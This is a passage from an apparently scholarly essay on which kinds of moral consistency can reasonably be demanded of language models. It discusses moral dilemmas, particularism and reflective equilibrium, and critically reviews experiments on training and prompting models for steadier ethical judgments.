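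Suppose Maya promises to drive her brother to hospital at three on Friday, and promises a colleague to speak at his hearing at ten that morning. The hearing then moves to three, so she must break one promise. The rule "keep your promises" is still consistent by Marcus's definition, because Maya could have kept both promises if the hearing had not moved. According to the abstract of Marcus's article on PhilArchive, such dilemmas are real, and guilt can be appropriate even though the rules are consistent.

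The solver check that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used on their dilemmas is similar to this idea but not the same. For a situation P and duties D₁ and D₂, the check requires P to be consistent with each duty separately but not with both together. Marcus's definition instead depends on whether people could satisfy both duties in some other situation, as Maya could if the hearing were at ten.

The answer depends on the formulas used to represent the duties. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues had a language model write them, and advised it to use direct opposites, "X" and "not X", where the values conflict. No situation satisfies both, so two sensible rules that clash only occasionally would look inconsistent by Marcus's definition. Their worked example, about stealing bread for a starving child, avoids this by making one duty conditional on the child's hunger. But it also lists the theft as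 a fact of the situation, which makes the duty not to steal impossible to satisfy, so the example would fail the team's own check.

A real contradiction does follow from Maya's two duties if one accepts two further principles. Write a for driving her brother and b for speaking at the hearing:

1. Maya ought to do a, and she ought to do b.
2. If she ought to do each, she ought to do both (the agglomeration principle).
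3. If she ought to do both, she can do both ("ought" implies "can").
4. She cannot do both.

Philosophers who believe in real dilemmas usually reject one of the two principles. Bernard Williams, for example, rejected agglomeration. Their opponents conclude that Maya never had two binding duties. They hold that either one promise overrides the other, or her only duty is to keep one or the other. In *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics* (1978), Terrance McConnell argues that an adequate moral theory must rule out real dilemmas. One practical attraction of this view is that a theory that requires two incompatible acts does not help Maya choose between them.

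A program that treats both principles as hard constraints implements McConnell's view. It has to delete one of Maya's duties, which may also delete the reason she owes someone an apology. A more neutral program could record both promises as reasons and require consistency only in the final advice. Its advice to Maya could then be to drive her brother and apologize to her colleague.

### Features that do not always count the same way

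Precedent models assume that a factor always favours the same side. Philosophers called particularists deny that this is true of morality. Jonathan Dancy, the best known of them, gives the example of someone who borrows a book and then learns that the lender stole it from a library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy argues that here it is no reason at all.

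This claim is stronger than the claim that rules have exceptions. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that one should not return a borrowed weapon to a friend who is out of his mind. The debt still matters, but preventing harm matters more. A program with numerical weights can represent this by giving harm a larger weight than debt. It cannot represent Dancy's case with one fixed weight for borrowing, because the weight would have to fall to zero when the lender is a thief. A developer could add a rule for stolen goods, but particularists expect that more such rules would always be needed.

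Under particularism, two cases that are alike in every respect still need the same judgment, and so do two wordings of one case. But particularists object to deriving the verdict on a new case from a short list of features that it shares with an old one. This objection applies more to formulas and precedent models than to tests of invariance.

### Revising rules as well as judgments

Delphi-Hybrid draws on John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium. A person using this method starts with moral judgments made calmly and without a personal stake, looks for principles that explain them, and revises whichever seems less credible when a judgment and a principle conflict. The process continues until nothing needs changing, though a new case can restart it.

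For example, a teacher may believe that one should never break a confidence, and also that she should report abuse at home when a pupil tells her about it in confidence. She can give up the rule or the judgment, but she will more likely add an exception to the rule for preventing serious harm. She can then test the amended rule on another case, such as a friend who admits in confidence to driving drunk.

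Most methods for enforcing consistency do not revise moral rules. BeliefBank's solver and semantic loss use fixed constraints, and Logic-Explainer uses a fixed list of principles. A MaxSAT solver can reject a general statement such as "stealing is always wrong" by comparing weights, but it cannot write a better rule. These tools come closer to Rawls's method when a person reviews the conflicts they find and decides whether to rewrite the rule.

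Reflective equilibrium does not guarantee validity. Someone who starts with prejudiced judgments may find principles that fit those judgments perfectly. Rawls's fuller version therefore requires people to consider rival moral theories and the arguments for them, which could expose a prejudice that fits well with everything else they believe.

### Whether to predict moral judgments at all

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) raise a more basic objection in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*. They argue that models like Delphi are unsafe at any accuracy, so no amount of consistency would make them acceptable. Averaging many guesses works for the weight of an ox because someone can check the weight. The average moral opinion may simply be a common prejudice, and they give the example of hostility to Roma people in parts of Europe. No particular person holds the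 combined view or is accountable for it. In their view, societies improve their ethics through open disagreement, and a model that issues verdicts leaves no room for it.

They also argue that Delphi's training data mix different kinds of judgment. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee while pregnant, which concerns health, and to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which concerns religious rules. A program that compares only the wording may report a contradiction between "you shouldn't drink coffee" as medical advice and "there is nothing wrong with drinking coffee" as a moral judgment, even though the two are compatible.

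In the 2021 paper that Talat and colleagues criticize, the Delphi team said that Delphi describes people's moral views and does not prescribe any. Fraser and colleagues recount that the team responded to early public criticism by labelling the online demonstration as research only, changing the software to prevent racist and sexist verdicts, and publishing a follow-up article. The article listed open problems, including which moral principles such systems learn without anyone stating them.

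Describing and prescribing are different, but Delphi blurs the distinction because its output reads "it's wrong" rather than "most of the people we asked would call this wrong". Talat and colleagues hold that giving a moral judgment is prescriptive in any context, so a disclaimer cannot change what the model does.

The defence that a model only describes people's moral views also makes it harder to justify removing contradictions. Majority views can contradict each other, as in the discursive dilemma, and a faithful description would preserve that conflict, perhaps by reporting what share of people hold each view. A developer who removes the conflict must choose which view to override, and is then no longer only describing what people think. Explicit constraints at least make that choice visible, which partly answers the objection, though the people affected may still have no say.

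### Training a model on the quality of its arguments

De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, tested whether a model that argues better also judges better. They trained a small version of Google's Gemma 4 on 156 dilemmas from *Les Misérables*, *Pride and Prejudice*, *Moby-Dick* and *Crime and Punishment*. They paired each dilemma with five ethical frameworks, making 780 prompts. Training went through the set twice, in rounds that worked as follows:

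1. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, all arguing from the assigned framework.
2. The same model compares every pair of answers for the quality of their logic, rhetoric and response to objections. There are 28 pairs, and it judges each in both orders. If its preference changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
3. A statistical model turns the results into a strength s for each answer. The probability that answer i beats answer j is e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν·e^(sⱼ)), where ν is above 1 to leave room for ties. With ν = 2, two equally strong answers each win a third of the time and tie a third of the time.
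4. The program subtracts a penalty for answers longer than the others in the group, then compares each answer's reward with the average of the other seven. Training makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely.

No one tells the model which side of a dilemma is right. The solver confirms that the two duties conflict, but its formulas cannot express that one duty outweighs the other. The researchers suggest that soft constraints, as in MaxSAT, could add this weighting.

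The model was reasonably accurate at judging arguments. On pairs that people had rated, it chose the argument they preferred 78.5% of the time, counting only pairs where its choice did not depend on the order of the arguments. The figure for a model several times larger was 80.4%.

The team then tested the trained model on three other tasks. It answered 680 ambiguous dilemmas with the options in both orders. It gave advice on 1,391 everyday posts, each in its original form and in a version told from the other side. It also picked the moral of each of 709 fables from five options. The table also shows results for the untrained model with four worked examples in its prompt, which either demonstrated the behaviour the researchers wanted ("chosen") or did not ("random").

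| Measure | Untrained | Trained | Four chosen examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict reverses with the order of options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Sides with the narrator in both versions | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% | 48.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% | 81.4% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Picks the right moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | – | – |

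Training more than halved the reversals, but no measure of validity improved. One explanation the researchers offer, but have not tested, is that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts uses the premises that are easiest to use, which are the ones the user supplied.

The researchers treat the model's tendency to side with the narrator as a measure of validity, but it is also a measure of consistency. If a model tells each party to a quarrel that they are in the right, both verdicts can be correct only if neither party was at fault. Training therefore made the model more consistent when the options were in a different order, but not when a different party told the story. The study shows that one kind of consistency can improve while another kind, and validity, do not.

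The improvement also did not extend to comparing pairs of arguments. After training, the model's preference changed with the order of the arguments in 38.5% of cases, up from 29.9% before.

Training mainly changed the model's style. By the second pass, the model used "must" and "should" 24% to 49% more often, depending on the framework, and generally used "because" and "although" less. Of the stylistic features the researchers tracked, the reward favoured "must" and "should" most. A reader could easily mistake this firmer tone for better judgment.

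The worked examples reduced reversals more than training did, but they also led the model to choose neither option more often. It labeled five of 587 clear-cut dilemmas impossible to resolve without examples, 32 with the chosen examples, and 103 with the random ones. Choosing neither option may itself lower the reversal rate, because "neither" is the same answer in either order. The random examples also raised reversals on clear-cut dilemmas from 1.2% to 4.4%.

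Some of the figures are uncertain. Each model scored how often its own replies accepted the user's framing, except that the untrained model's replies with examples were scored by the version without examples. A larger model found that 54.3% of replies accepted the framing before training and 58.6% did after, which confirms the direction of the change but not its level. The fable test measures whether a model understands a story's intended lesson, which is only part of moral judgment. The researchers trained each version of the model only once. However, two variants, one with invented dilemmas and one that also trained the model's private reasoning, showed the same split. Both were about as steady under reordering as the main version, and both sided with the narrator more often than it did.

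### Making models keep to one framework

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* tests a more demanding kind of consistency. Six OpenAI models judged 100 scenarios under four conditions, which varied whether the prompt required four reasoning steps or left the format open, and whether it allowed any ethical frameworks or only one.

| Average accuracy | Any framework | One fixed framework |
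|---|---|---|
| Four reasoning steps | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Open format | 53.8% | 54.0% |

The models followed the instruction, with the assigned framework dominant in about 96% of responses. Reasoning in steps raised accuracy by 7 points when models could combine frameworks, but did not help when they could not. This pattern held for five of the six models. The researchers conclude that combining frameworks in an organized way improves moral judgment. Naturally steady reasoning was slightly more accurate, which they conclude is probably because easy cases produce both steadiness and correct answers.

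The experiment is better evidence than that correlation, because the researchers controlled which models had to keep to one framework. But the figures for a fixed framework are averages over five frameworks, some of which may suit a scenario badly. One of them, contractarianism, bases morality on rules that self-interested people would agree to. In the main part of the study, GPT-5 and two open models kept to one framework by choice in 621 reasoning sequences, and that framework was never contractarianism. Contractarianism alone is unlikely to explain the whole drop in accuracy, since accuracy under it would have to be about 24%. Still, the averages don't show whether models would do as well with a well-chosen framework as with a free choice.

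Mixed reasoning also has an advantage because the reference answers come from datasets that mostly record ordinary moral opinion, which does not follow any one theory. A model told to reason as a utilitarian might do so correctly and still give a different answer from the reference. The experiment therefore shows that a fixed framework makes models worse at predicting common judgments, but a committed utilitarian would not accept that it makes the models' own judgments worse.

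In the study's persuasion test, drifting reasoning was easier to overturn than steady reasoning, which supports the view that steadier reasoning is better. The table breaks this result down by argument, with 20 reasoning sequences of each kind.

| Argument against the model's judgment | Steady: judgment changed | Drifting: judgment changed |
|---|---|---|
| The opposite view has better consequences | 40% | 80% |
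| Leading ethicists hold the opposite view | 95% | 100% |
| The judgment would cause someone great suffering | 70% | 85% |
| **All three** | **68.3%** | **88.3%** |

Most of the difference comes from the argument about consequences. That argument may have added little to steady sequences that already relied on consequences, and it may have seemed irrelevant in those that relied on duties. The wording of the challenges also mattered. The challenge about ethicists asked how the model would revise its judgment, which assumes that it will, while the one about consequences asked whether it would reconsider. A "changed" judgment could be a small modification or a reversal.

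The statistical test treats the 120 challenges as independent, though each sequence received three of them, so the reported p-value of 0.015 overstates the evidence. It is also unclear how much resistance is desirable. The challenges cited invented studies and expert panels, which should not have changed a model's judgments, but a model that never revised any judgment would also get a perfect score. Including some good arguments would have shown whether a model with steady reasoning resists only bad ones.

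The human coherence ratings showed no advantage for keeping one framework, but they are hard to interpret. Three graduate research assistants gave average scores of 81.2 to sequences that kept one framework, 81.3 to those that left it and returned, and 81.2 to those that switched often. Random variation would normally produce differences of about 1.6 points, so the raters may have given similar scores to everything. Their agreement on individual sequences was also only fair.

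A language model did rate steady sequences as more coherent. But the researchers had shown it which framework dominated each step and told it to give high scores for keeping to one, so its ratings only confirm that it followed instructions. The human raters did not see these labels and may not have noticed when the framework changed. The researchers also tried to steer models towards steadier reasoning, but this did not settle whether steadiness helps.

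### Which kinds of consistency to demand

The arguments and experiments bear differently on each kind of consistency.

| Kind | Safe to demand? | Main condition or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Order of options | yes | the order must carry no information |
| Paraphrase | yes | the new wording must describe the same act with the same facts |
| Same verdict whoever tells the story | mostly | the two accounts must contain the same facts |
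| Negation | yes, for final verdicts | the sentences must be contradictories, and "should" must have the same sense in both |
| Transitivity | mostly | a few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, reject it for "better than" |
| Cases under a general rule | contested | most moral rules have exceptions, and particularists doubt that a complete rule exists |
| No conflicting duties | contested | philosophers disagree about whether real dilemmas exist |
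| Steady framework | contested | fixing one lowered accuracy, though steady reasoning resisted persuasion better |

The kinds of consistency that are safe to demand require little moral theory. Almost no one thinks that the order of two options affects what is right, so if a model's judgment changes when the options are swapped, a developer can treat that as a fault without knowing the correct answer. The contested kinds require someone to decide which exceptions a rule has, whether duties can conflict, or which ethical framework is correct. A developer can still impose them for a particular purpose. A hospital might want every recommendation to follow its published ethics code, and could defend that choice to patients and staff.

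The results of De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues show that even a safe kind of consistency can be a poor training target. Delphi-Hybrid, another attempt to improve consistency, also had mixed effects on accuracy. When a model reverses its judgment, the reversal is most useful as a reason to check which of the two answers is right.
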